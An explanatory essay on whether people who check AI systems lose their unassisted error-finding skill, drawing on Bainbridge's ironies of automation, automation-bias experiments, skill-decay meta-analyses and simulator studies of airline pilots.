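# Loss of Unassisted Skill among People Who Check AI

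## What is the worry, and whom does it concern?

People who check AI systems increasingly use AI to do it. Programmers review AI-written code after another AI has searched it for bugs, and safety researchers have one model grade another model's behaviour. An overseer is a person responsible for checking an AI system or its output, and an overseer's unassisted skill is what they can do with the AI switched off, especially finding errors. The worry is that this skill depends on practice, so experienced overseers will lose it once AI takes over the work that exercised it, and newcomers will never build it. Psychologists described much the same problem decades ago among control-room operators and pilots.

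In *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, the economist Li Gan and the AI safety researcher Eric Gan (2026) imagine an organisation that uses AI to help maintain an important software service. Staff review every change, but an automated checker that helps them find errors does most of the detailed checking. The checker works well, reviews get faster, and people seldom have to diagnose a fault alone. Then the checker goes down, or the software changes so much that the checker can no longer reliably cover part of it. Under company policy, experienced staff will then review the changes instead. But neither the policy nor the staff's good results while the checker was running establishes that they can still recognise the errors without it.

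### Who the overseers are

Oversight is rarely one person's job. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system, and intervening when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it. In their radiology example, three people oversee an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans. A radiologist corrects its mistakes on individual patients, a senior radiologist audits the decisions, and a safety officer watches for decline in the tool's performance over time. The EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

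Evaluators and safety researchers inside the laboratories test the most capable general-purpose models, and outside organisations check the laboratories' conclusions. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research. METR originally judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support that conclusion. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Code reviewers probably far outnumber all of these overseers.

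AI already does much of the work around the people who check it. *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives an unusually full account of practice at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged. Claude also reviews proposed changes before they merge and judges which coding sessions count as successes. Claude agents also ran a safety research project on whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment.

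Other organisations are moving the same way. AI performs more than one in five code reviews on the code-hosting site GitHub, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and more than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every proposed change. In a 2026 survey by LeadDev, a publication for software managers, 68% of respondents said that AI had influenced how they review code, and 86% of those used it to find issues before a person looked. Outside evaluators also use AI to check their work. In an estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's staff, METR researcher Kwa (2026) noted that Claude had checked the mathematics and no second human had.

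These tools can catch bugs that people miss. When Anthropic reran its automated reviewer over old changes, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, all of which skilled engineers had let through. Human review was not always thorough before AI, either. Anthropic acknowledges in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that, before it introduced the tool, many changes were only skimmed and only 16% received substantive comments. A clean change needs no comment, so the figure understates the attention people paid. Still, reviewers who only skimmed changes were not getting practice that AI could take away.

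### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of the problem, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), is much older than AI tools. It describes industrial plants in which an automatic system controls the process while a human operator stands by. In Bainbridge's account, designers automate every task they know how to automate, often because they think people are unreliable, and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't.

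Operators need skill to take over from automation, but automation has removed the daily work that maintained it. Bainbridge observed that physical skills, especially fine timing, deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring "may now be an inexperienced one". Such an operator may overcorrect and set the plant oscillating. Knowledge fades too, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, and classroom teaching does not replace that experience.

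Losing skill matters more because operators take over when something has gone wrong, and these unusual cases call for more skill than an ordinary day. The loss can also stay hidden for years. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants, "riding on their skills", as Bainbridge put it, but the next generation could not be expected to have those skills.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even motivated people cannot attend effectively for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. More fundamentally, if designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a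 person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

Bainbridge's paper is five pages of reasoning from scattered studies, and she measured no operator's decline herself. Her plant operators also worked under more time pressure than most people who check AI. An operator may have minutes or seconds to act, whereas a code reviewer can usually take the afternoon, and Bainbridge thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, nevertheless extend her argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces reasoning, plans and actions faster than its user can read them, so the user is again under time pressure.

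### Four failures that look alike

A person overseeing an AI may miss an error without having lost any skill. One common cause of missed errors is automation bias, which means deferring to a tool's advice, or missing what the tool fails to flag, while using it. *Automation*, Skitka's report on experiments for NASA, describes a test of 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They tracked a moving target, responded to points on a map and watched four gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges never were.

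On six of the 100 events the aid stayed silent. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. On six other events the aid gave advice that the instruments contradicted, and students followed that advice 3.92 times on average. They estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was 94%. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. The trials lasted little more than an hour in total, too short for anyone to lose a skill. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

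Another overseer may have the skill and distrust the tool, but have lost track of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly lacks that understanding. A programmer who has approved an agent's changes for a month without following them closely is in much the same position.

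Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a person's work no longer exercises it. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because AI did the work during training. *Educational Strategies for Clinical Supervision of Artificial Intelligence Use* (Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin, 2025), a review for doctors who teach, uses both terms. In *AI-Induced Deskilling in Medicine*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues call something close to never-skilling "upskilling inhibition". They also found that writers on medical AI disagree about whether over-reliance on AI causes deskilling or results from it.

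The confusion affects how people read evidence. Abdulnour and colleagues mention a study in which more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical cases. We cannot tell from that figure alone whether the students deferred to answers they could have corrected or never knew enough to correct them.

Testing the same person under different conditions can distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a code reviewer, Dana, has worked with an automated checker for two years, and her employer plants 20 known mistakes, called seeded errors, in code for her to review. The table shows how many she would find under each failure if it occurred alone.

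| Dana's problem | Checker working | Checker off, after a day to study the code | Checker off, dropped into a live project | Checker running but flagging no seeded error | Her best score before she had the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 18 | 15 | 15 | 6 | 15 |
| Lost track of the situation | 18 | 15 | 7 | 15 | 15 |
| Deskilling | 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 15 |
| Never-skilling | 18 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

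In everyday work, Dana's employer sees only the column where the checker is working, and every row there is the same. Switching the checker off reveals the missing skill if Dana first has time to study the code. Without that time, a skilled reviewer who has lost track of the code looks like one who has forgotten how to review. The fifth column, where the checker is silent, reveals automation bias, because Dana relaxes only when she believes something else is checking the code.

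Telling deskilling from never-skilling requires an earlier score. Many organisations may not have one, because nobody tested reviewers before the checker arrived. The next best comparison is with people who reached the same career stage without a checker. Real results would also be messier than the table. Dana might have two of these problems at once, and a gap of two or three errors out of 20 could easily be due to chance. A reviewer who flags everything will also find every seeded error, but the review will be useless.

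### The chain of claims

The worry about overseers rests on four claims, and it needs all of them.

1. Using AI reduces the practice that overseers get.
2. Overseers who get less practice lose unassisted skill, or never gain it.
3. Catching an AI system's errors requires that skill.
4. Unassisted checking still matters when good automated checkers exist.

Automation bias does not depend on any of these. Skitka's students missed events within an hour of starting, so an experiment in which people overlook errors while an AI helps them does not show that they have lost skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) presents the whole chain as established fact, but the one error rate it gives, about 55% in flight simulators, measures automation bias. For the loss of skill, it gives the example of an imagined lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead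 of writing them.

Whether AI reduces practice depends on the skill. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One participant estimated that the job had shifted by more than 70% towards reviewing and revising code, which suggests more practice at checking code and less at writing it. Others said that Claude took them straight to a problem, so they no longer learned about the surrounding system along the way. These are impressions from an AI company's own employees, and nobody tested their skills.

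Evidence that people lose skills without practice has to come from those whose unassisted performance has been measured, such as pilots, or doctors whose detection rates in colonoscopies without AI fell after their clinics adopted it. How quickly skills are lost and recovered matters as much as the loss itself. One Anthropic engineer was sure of losing skills but thought they "could come back if they ever needed to". If skills return within days, an organisation can let them lapse in many settings, but if they take a year, they won't return in time for an emergency.

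Anthropic's staff study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which supervising Claude takes the coding skills that overusing Claude may erode. But perhaps people can spot bugs in programs they could no longer write, in which case being less able to write code would harm oversight less than it seems.

Some engineers reject the final claim. One objected that talk of "getting rusty" assumes coding will someday return to what it was before capable AI, which the engineer did not expect. But an automated checker can fail, as in Gan and Gan's software team. It can also run normally while missing the kinds of error that the system under review tends to make, a particular risk when Claude reviews code that Claude wrote. Somebody has to notice in either case, which is Bainbridge's problem of the broken alarm. Her point about judgement, however, suggests that practice would achieve little where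 an AI system has become much better at a task than the people overseeing it, because even a well-practised overseer may fail to see its mistakes.

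## How fast do skills fade when they are not used?

Most of what psychologists know about losing a skill comes from experiments in which people learn a task, go days or months without doing it, and are tested again. In 1998, Arthur and colleagues published the best-known combined analysis of these experiments, covering 189 results from 53 articles. To compare tasks as different as typing and landing a simulated lunar module, they expressed every loss in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. A loss of one standard deviation moves someone from the middle of a group to about the 16th percentile.

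Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, a doctoral dissertation, reproduces their figures for each interval.

| Time without practice | Results pooled | Average loss, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Under a day | 3 | none |
| 1 to 7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8 to 14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15 to 28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29 to 90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
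| 91 to 180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181 to 365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| Over a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Longer gaps generally went with larger losses, but the trend is uneven, probably because each row pools different tasks. In several experiments, people memorised nonsense syllables, which they may well forget within days. Half of the results came from gaps of a week or less, and only three came from gaps of more than a year. Tatel's text gives the loss for those three as 1.40, not 1.27, so neither figure is certain.

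Arthur and colleagues found that people lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones, and three times as much accuracy as speed (1.02 standard deviations against 0.33). *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training* (Wang, 2010) pooled 111 results from research relevant to workplaces and found a smaller average loss of 0.38 standard deviations. In that analysis, losses did not rise steadily with time, and they were greatest on tasks with moderate mental demand and little physical demand. Reading code and auditing a decision fit that description fairly well.

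Tatel's own analysis is much larger, with 1,352 results from 457 sources, but it covers only skills with a physical component, such as inserting a breathing tube or putting a golf ball. According to the journal version, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), people lose about 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed for each month without practice. They lose half of their training gains after about six and a half months for accuracy and 13 months for speed.

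Both analyses find that people lose roughly one standard deviation after six months to a year, but they disagree about the first week. When Tatel applied Arthur's method to physical skills alone, using studies from the same period, the loss of accuracy in that week was only 0.13 standard deviations.

### A year without practice, in percentiles

Tatel's model predicts that a year without practice lowers accuracy by 1.18 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a person who was average when training ended would fall to about the 12th percentile of the scores recorded then. The predicted loss in speed, 0.90 standard deviations, would put the same person at the 18th percentile, and Arthur's figure for gaps of six months to a year would put them at the 15th. Someone who finished training at the 90th percentile and lost as much accuracy as the average person would fall to about the 54th.

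A large drop in percentile can reflect a small change in skill. Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, could find 15 of 20 seeded errors unaided. If the standard deviation among reviewers like her is two errors, a loss of 1.18 standard deviations means she finds two or three fewer errors. If the standard deviation is one error, she finds about one fewer, although her percentile falls just as far.

The prediction is also uncertain. Time without practice explained about 14% of the variation between accuracy results in Tatel's data, and only 14 of the 493 gaps lasted more than a year. Tatel also fitted a straight line, which predicts a loss of 2.12 standard deviations in accuracy after two years, although training added only 1.49 on average. People who stop practising rarely end up worse than beginners, so the loss must level off eventually.

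Most of these studies tested people who had only recently learned the skill, and experienced people may retain more. *The Doing* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on skill retention, describes a test of 15 naval aviators on simulated carrier landings. Those who had not flown for a year did slightly worse than current pilots, and those who had not flown for two years did no worse than those who had not flown for one. But experience doesn't always protect people. In another study in the review, commercial pilots' performance on check flights kept declining until about five and a half years after they qualified.

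A more basic problem with applying these rates to overseers is that Tatel left out letter detection and visual search, because they involve little movement. Spotting a flaw in a page of code is more like those tasks than like golf. The most precise estimate of monthly loss therefore comes from skills unlike most of an overseer's work.

### Steering lasts longer than procedures

Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer tested what people remember of flying after four months without practice, in an experiment they reported in 1960 and published in a journal in 1971. The participants were 26 undergraduates, according to *Degradation of Learned Skills*, a review for NASA by Gardlin and Sitterley (1972), though later accounts such as *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014) call them pilots. The students had four hours of classroom teaching, then either five or ten 50-minute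 sessions in a flight simulator.

Four months later, the students could still control the aircraft. Those who had trained for ten sessions were measurably worse only at holding their airspeed, and no group needed more than four practice runs to regain its old standard. The students lost more skill at procedures, the fixed sequences of actions they had learned. Their extra mistakes amounted to 16.5% of all possible mistakes for those who had ten training sessions and 20.1% for those who had five. The losses were largest on procedures they carried out without flying at the same time, at 20.9% and 28.2% respectively.

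Gawron reports a similar gap in a study of simulated spacecraft control. People could still steer reasonably well for about three months without practice, but they were much worse at procedures after one month.

One likely reason is feedback. A pilot who drifts off altitude sees the needle move and corrects the error, and each correction is practice. Often nothing in the cockpit reveals a skipped step in a procedure, so the pilot has to recall each step from memory. Gardlin and Sitterley attribute the gap largely to how the tasks are organised, and reject the idea that steering and procedures are two different kinds of skill. Each moment of steering leads into the next, whereas the steps of a procedure may follow an arbitrary order. They cite an experiment in which people with little training retained a procedure better when its steps followed a systematic pattern. An overseer who understands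 why one check leads to the next may therefore remember the checks longer than someone who memorised a list.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, regulators used the 1971 paper as guidance when they set minimum requirements for recent flying. Pilots can go almost two years without flying and still fly by sight without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is about six months. However, the students in the experiment only had to remember what to do next, not work out what was wrong in an unfamiliar situation. The second task is closer to what overseers do, and later simulator tests of airline pilots examined it more directly.

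### Forgotten skills can come back quickly

Someone who fails a test after a long gap may still relearn the skill much faster than they first learned it. In one of the earliest studies, the psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained for 11 days. Hill learned to type over five months of daily practice, then tested how quickly the skill returned after 25 years and again after 50, when Hill was over 80. According to Tatel, performance in these early studies had dropped at first, but relearning took less time than the original learning. Gardlin and Sitterley's review also found that people typically regained their old standard in fewer than half the original number of practice trials. In one experiment, people recovered as much as 75% of the loss within five minutes.

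In a 1971 study that Gawron describes, commercial pilots who had lost proficiency also regained it quickly, with 25 minutes of ground teaching and an hour and a half of flying. Private pilots needed 50 minutes of teaching and two and a half hours of flying. Gardlin and Sitterley add that recovery takes longer after longer gaps and for harder tasks, and that procedures take much longer to recover than steering.

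These results partly support the Anthropic engineer who thought that lost coding skills could come back if needed. They also show that the measured loss depends on which attempts researchers count. An average over many attempts includes relearning and so understates how badly the first attempt went, while the first attempt alone may make a loss that lasts a few hours look permanent. Which measure matters more depends on the job. The first attempt matters most in Tatel's example, cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), where the first few compressions may decide whether the patient lives.

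Relearning also requires feedback. Swift could see a mistyped letter on the page, but a reviewer who misses a bug usually gets no sign of it, so unaided reviewing may not rebuild the skill unless someone later points out the missed errors. A reviewer who improves much faster than a newcomer would is probably recovering an old skill, so the speed of improvement can help distinguish deskilling from never-skilling when there is no earlier score.

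### Does AI help speed up the loss?

In all of these experiments people largely stopped doing the task, but overseers who use AI keep working. Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, argue that they may lose skill anyway, because a person can keep doing a job but stop using one of its skills. A radiologist whose AI highlights suspicious areas still reads scans all day, but may rarely search one without help.

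They expect AI to erode people's skills more than older automation such as autopilots. An autopilot follows rules its designers wrote and mostly takes over control of the aircraft. AI assistants recognise patterns, weigh possible outcomes and suggest what to do. These are mental skills, which fade faster than physical ones, so people who hand them over lose practice in the skills that most need it.

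Macnamara and colleagues also think that people may not notice their skills fading when they use AI. Someone who has not flown for a year knows they are rusty, but a surgeon whose AI-assisted operations keep going well has no such warning and may never ask how the operations would have gone without the AI.

Macnamara and colleagues call their paper a theoretical perspective, and they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect users' skill. They had evidence for their premises from pilots and the meta-analyses, but their conclusion about AI was a prediction. Its weakest point is the assumption that working with AI counts as disuse. Tatel found that people's accuracy declined more slowly when they had even occasional opportunities to perform the task, and a radiologist who looks at hundreds of scans with AI may be getting some practice at searching them. Researchers have since begun testing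 the prediction on clinicians.

Some direct evidence supports the claim that AI hides the loss, though the participants were not experts. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. In the final round, those who had asked for AI solved 3.42 items a minute, against 3.86 for those who had not. Their scores while using AI overstated how well they would do alone by an average of 0.22 items a minute. But participants chose whether to ask for help, so weaker solvers may have asked more often.

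People can also misjudge their own skill. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), 27% of participants reported that they had become better at detecting misinformation while their measured performance fell. They got worse at spotting fake items, the part of the task most like an overseer's job, and stayed about as good at recognising real ones.

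### The record of earlier digital tools

The largest studies mostly contradict the long-standing worry that new tools weaken people's minds. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin of 57 studies with more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used digital technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. It also cites two meta-analyses of classroom calculator use, covering 79 and 54 studies, in which calculators improved students' arithmetic and problem-solving skills.

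Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might differ from earlier tools because it helps people put their thoughts together, whereas earlier tools stored information or did calculations and left that work to people. They describe this as a hypothesis with early and limited support.

Studies of earlier tools would be weak evidence about overseers even if generative AI affected people in the same way. Benge and Scullin studied cognitive impairment, and a radiologist can get worse at finding small tumours unaided without coming close to impairment. Their result is also an association. Older people whose minds are failing may give up their computers, which would produce the same pattern even if computers did not protect them. The calculator studies do concern a particular skill, but they took place in classrooms, where the purpose was to teach it, whereas an overseer's employer mainly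 wants the review done.

Navigation is a closer comparison, because people hand that one skill to a tool in everyday life. Margondai and colleagues cite a study in which habitual GPS users had worse spatial memory, which also declined more steeply over three years.

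## Did cockpit automation erode pilots' skills?

Automation has taken over most of airline pilots' flying, so pilots can show whether people who do a job every day still lose skills that the job once exercised. On a modern airliner, automation can control the aircraft from just after take-off until it lands. Pilots must be able to take over at any moment, and researchers can test them by switching off the automation in a simulator. The results suggest that pilots who have rarely flown by hand lately do it less well, and that they have more trouble keeping track of a flight and diagnosing faults than steering. But the main studies tested each pilot only once, so they did not directly measure a decline.

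### Flying a 747 without the computers

The NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The volunteers, all from US airlines, averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They had flown 73% of those hours in aircraft with a flight management computer, which holds the whole route, tracks the aircraft's position and directs it to each point in turn. Each pilot flew into an airport that most of them had never used. A copilot working for the experimenters carried out routine tasks on request but never pointed out a problem.

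The researchers tested steering at three levels of automation. At the highest, the autopilot flew and the pilot supervised. At the middle level, the pilot steered by hand with help from an automatic throttle and a flight director, a display that shows which way to move the controls. At the lowest, the pilot had only the basic instruments. The researchers counted only large errors, such as straying more than 10 knots from an assigned speed or 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

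Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised with all of these aids off, but most could still fly without them. Using only the basic instruments on arrival, they missed 1 of 48 assigned courses, 7 of 48 speeds and 5 of 48 altitudes. With the autopilot on, they missed no courses, four speeds and one altitude, a difference small enough to be chance. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away. During that climb, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds at one of the two hand-flown levels and 2 of 32 at the other.

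The pilots did worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer and had them find their way by radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their careers but no longer practised. Fifteen of the 16 could tune a beacon correctly, and 15 could fly to it, so they remembered how the equipment worked. The serious errors came from losing track of where the flight was and what should happen next. Four pilots read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the navigation tasks without an error.

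Pilots who can steer but lose track of where they are resemble the students in Mengelkoch's experiment, who forgot procedures faster than they forgot how to steer. But the pilots had kept flying, averaging 623 hours in the previous year.

### When the instruments were wrong

Casner's team also fed the pilots false readings, the closest task in this research to catching a machine's error. Without telling the pilots, they switched off warnings from the 747 system that normally spots instrument failures and recommends responses. They then made the pilot's own altimeter lag, skewed the pilot's heading indicator and, in a final test, blocked the sensors so that every airspeed reading in the cockpit was wrong. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

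| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots noticed almost every fault. When the altimeter or heading indicator failed, the obvious next step was to look at the other instruments, which were working, but only 69% of pilots did so for the altimeter and 63% for the heading indicator. In the altimeter test, 75% ignored the flight director and followed the faulty reading until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude.

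All five pilots who did not cross-check the altimeter went off altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who cross-checked it. At least nine pilots diagnosed the fault but still went off altitude, presumably because they diagnosed it too late. Someone checking an AI's output could fail in the same way, by noticing that an answer looks odd but approving it before finding out why.

The airspeed fault was the most dangerous because no instrument showed the true speed. An aircraft that flies too slowly stalls, which means its wings stop producing enough lift, and the control column shakes to warn the pilot. At the first warning, 14 of the 16 pilots lowered the nose, but only five added power. Eight pilots had at most two warnings, and the other eight had between four and 13.

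Seven of the 16 pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other pilots on any of the three faults. Casner's team suspected that pilots rehearse a few familiar failures in this training, which does not prepare them for others.

It is hard to say how much of this was lost skill. The pilots believed the warning system was working, so they were in the same position as Dana, the imaginary code reviewer, when her automated checker is running but flags nothing. Some may have taken the lack of a warning to mean that nothing was wrong, which would be automation bias, and others may no longer have known how to track down a fault. The navigation test is cleaner evidence of lost skill, because the pilots knew the computer was off.

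### Did wandering minds cause the errors?

Casner's team proposed that pilots keep their mental skills as long as they closely follow what the computer is doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something unrelated. They reported unrelated thoughts 20% of the time when the flight management computer was navigating and 5% of the time when they navigated themselves.

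Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also set off more stall warnings during the airspeed fault (0.76). Steering errors showed no such relationship.

These correlations fit the proposal but do not establish it. Nobody assigned pilots to pay attention or daydream, so a third factor, such as tiredness, could have caused both the wandering thoughts and the errors. Distraction during the session could also have caused errors without any loss of skill. The proposal concerns how pilots behave over years of ordinary flights, which one day in a simulator may not represent. With only 16 pilots, a measured correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true one between about 0.1 and 0.8.

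The experiment also had no earlier scores and no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it cannot show that these pilots had ever navigated better. Some later writers have treated it as evidence that they had. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, credits the NASA team with finding a decline of about 30% over four months without practice, and uses that figure to calculate how often pilots should train. The NASA team measured no decline over time. Both numbers appear in its paper, but 30% is the share of the variation in navigation errors associated with mind-wandering, and four months is the gap in Mengelkoch's experiment.

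### Recent practice and steady flying

Ebbatson (2009) tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-cost airline for a doctoral thesis, *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, which led to a journal article in 2010. The pilots had all just passed their annual licence check. Ebbatson then gave them a harder exercise, an approach in a crosswind with one engine shut down and no autopilot, flight director or automatic throttle. Low cloud forced every pilot to abandon the landing and climb away.

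An examiner rated 78% of the pilots as good at hand-flying and the other 22% as tolerable but weak. A second examiner independently rated 16 of the flights and agreed on all but one. All the pilots had passed the same official check, so passing it did not distinguish those who flew well by hand from those who were weak.

The number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month moderately predicted their performance, while their total flying hours did not predict any part of it. Pilots had flown three such approaches on average, and some had flown none. Those who had flown more kept a steadier airspeed (a correlation of 0.44, after adjusting for total hours) and moved the controls less. Pilots with more hours on older aircraft with little automation did not follow the flight path more accurately.

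Ebbatson compared recent hand-flying practice with about 70 measurements and found 12 relationships, of which three or four could be coincidence. The airspeed result is too strong to dismiss as coincidence. A bigger problem is that pilots partly choose how often they fly by hand. Pilots who are good at it may enjoy it and do it more, so skill may have led to practice as well as the reverse.

Long-haul pilots have less choice, because they make few landings. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at a European airline. The captains had made an average of 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. The airline scheduled nearly all of them for the test, which avoided the bias of confident pilots volunteering. Near the end of a simulated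 flight, the autopilot failed and they had to land by hand.

Seven captains and two first officers strayed further from the approach path than the licensing standard allows. These counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, but the captains' typical deviation was also more than twice as large. However, the captains were on average 20 years older, had finished flight school about 25 years before the study, compared with less than five for the first officers, and flew an aircraft more than four times as heavy. Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledged that their design could not fully separate the effects of practice from those of age and experience.

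*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) partly separated the effects of rank and recent practice. It tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups, with captains and first officers from long-haul and short-haul fleets. Fleet predicted accuracy better than any other factor examined, and long-haul pilots were less accurate. Recent practice was a much better predictor than time since flight school, total hours or hours on the type of aircraft. Rank can't explain the difference between the fleets, but long-haul and short-haul pilots still differ in ways other than practice, including the aircraft they fly.

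These findings seem to contradict Casner's conclusion that steering skills were mostly intact, but much of the disagreement comes from how the researchers measured errors. Casner's team counted only large errors, whereas Haslbeck and Hoermann measured how far pilots deviated from the path. A pilot can drift noticeably without making an error large enough for Casner's team to count. Even Casner's team described the pilots' steering as somewhat rusty.

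The larger and better-controlled studies concern steering, the piloting skill least like overseeing an AI. Most of the direct evidence on diagnosing faults comes from Casner's study of 16 pilots.

### Pilots' confidence in their own flying

Pilots notice at least some of their skill loss. In Ebbatson's sample, 77% thought that flying highly automated aircraft had weakened their manual skills. Macnamara and colleagues predicted that people who use AI may not notice their skills fading, and pilots may still underestimate how much skill they have lost.

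Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, surveyed 30 US airline pilots about their basic instrument flying and then, without briefing them, had them fly five manoeuvres in a simulator with no autothrottle, flight director or navigation computer. A check pilot graded each manoeuvre from 1 to 5, where 4 was the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. Average grades ranged from under 2.4 for flying a holding pattern to 3.2 for take-offs, all below the certificate standard.

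Beforehand, all 30 pilots had agreed, strongly or somewhat, that they could fly a take-off with an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach on the basic instruments alone. Yet 79% also agreed that their instrument skills had declined. Their confidence is risky because a pilot who feels capable has little reason to ask for practice.

Gillen's results fit less well with the idea that skill depends on recent practice. Pilots of large long-range aircraft scored no worse than pilots of smaller ones, although they make far fewer take-offs and landings. The comparison could easily have missed a real difference, since one group had 12 pilots and the other 18. The pilots of smaller aircraft may also have had little relevant practice, because hand-flying with a flight director does not exercise the same skills as flying without one.

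### What these comparisons leave open

Each of these experiments tested different pilots on one occasion. If pilots who hand-fly often do better, lost skill could explain it, but so could any other difference between the groups. Haslbeck and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment by Veillette in which pilots used to more automation strayed further from the ideal flight path than pilots used to less. Casner's study lacked this comparison, but the airlines had not randomly assigned Veillette's pilots to their aircraft. Testing the same pilots repeatedly over several years, or randomly choosing some to hand-fly more often, would give stronger evidence.

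Simulator results may also overstate pilots' skills. Ebbatson cautioned that pilots are likely to do better in simulator tests than in real flight, especially in abnormal circumstances.

### Accidents and the safety record

Lost skill might still matter little if pilots seldom need it. The US government's transport auditors credited better automated systems with contributing to the country's "impressive safety record", but warned that they might be weakening manual skills (DOT Office of Inspector General, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, 2016). Automation can make flying safer overall while making pilots worse at flying without it, as long as it prevents more accidents than the lost skill causes. Failures that leave pilots with only basic instruments are also rare. Gillen counted two in ten years at one airline in the study, and both crews landed safely.

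When pilots do lose control, however, the result is often fatal. Leonidov found 73 loss-of-control accidents and incidents among commercial jets from 2010 to 2024. In 41 of them (56%), the reports cited poor manual flying, slow recognition of the aircraft's state or wrong control inputs. This percentage doesn't measure how often automation eroded pilots' skills, because a pilot who recognises a problem slowly or makes a wrong input may never have been better at it. Leonidov acknowledges that the effect of lost skill on accident rates is hard to isolate.

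Well-known crashes also call for caution, because an accident report can show that a crew flew badly, but usually not how well the same crew would have flown ten years earlier. Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crashes of Air France flight 447 in the Atlantic in 2009 and Asiana flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013 as signs of inadequate manual flying skills. In the Asiana case, according to the transport auditors, US accident investigators found that the crew had misunderstood the automation, let the airspeed decay through poor monitoring and failed to abandon the landing properly. These are mostly failures to supervise a machine, and more practice at steering might not have prevented them.

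### What regulators did about it

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, responded before most of this research was complete. In a one-page safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), the FAA reported an increase in handling errors, based on an analysis of flight data. It encouraged airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand, for example when their workload was low.

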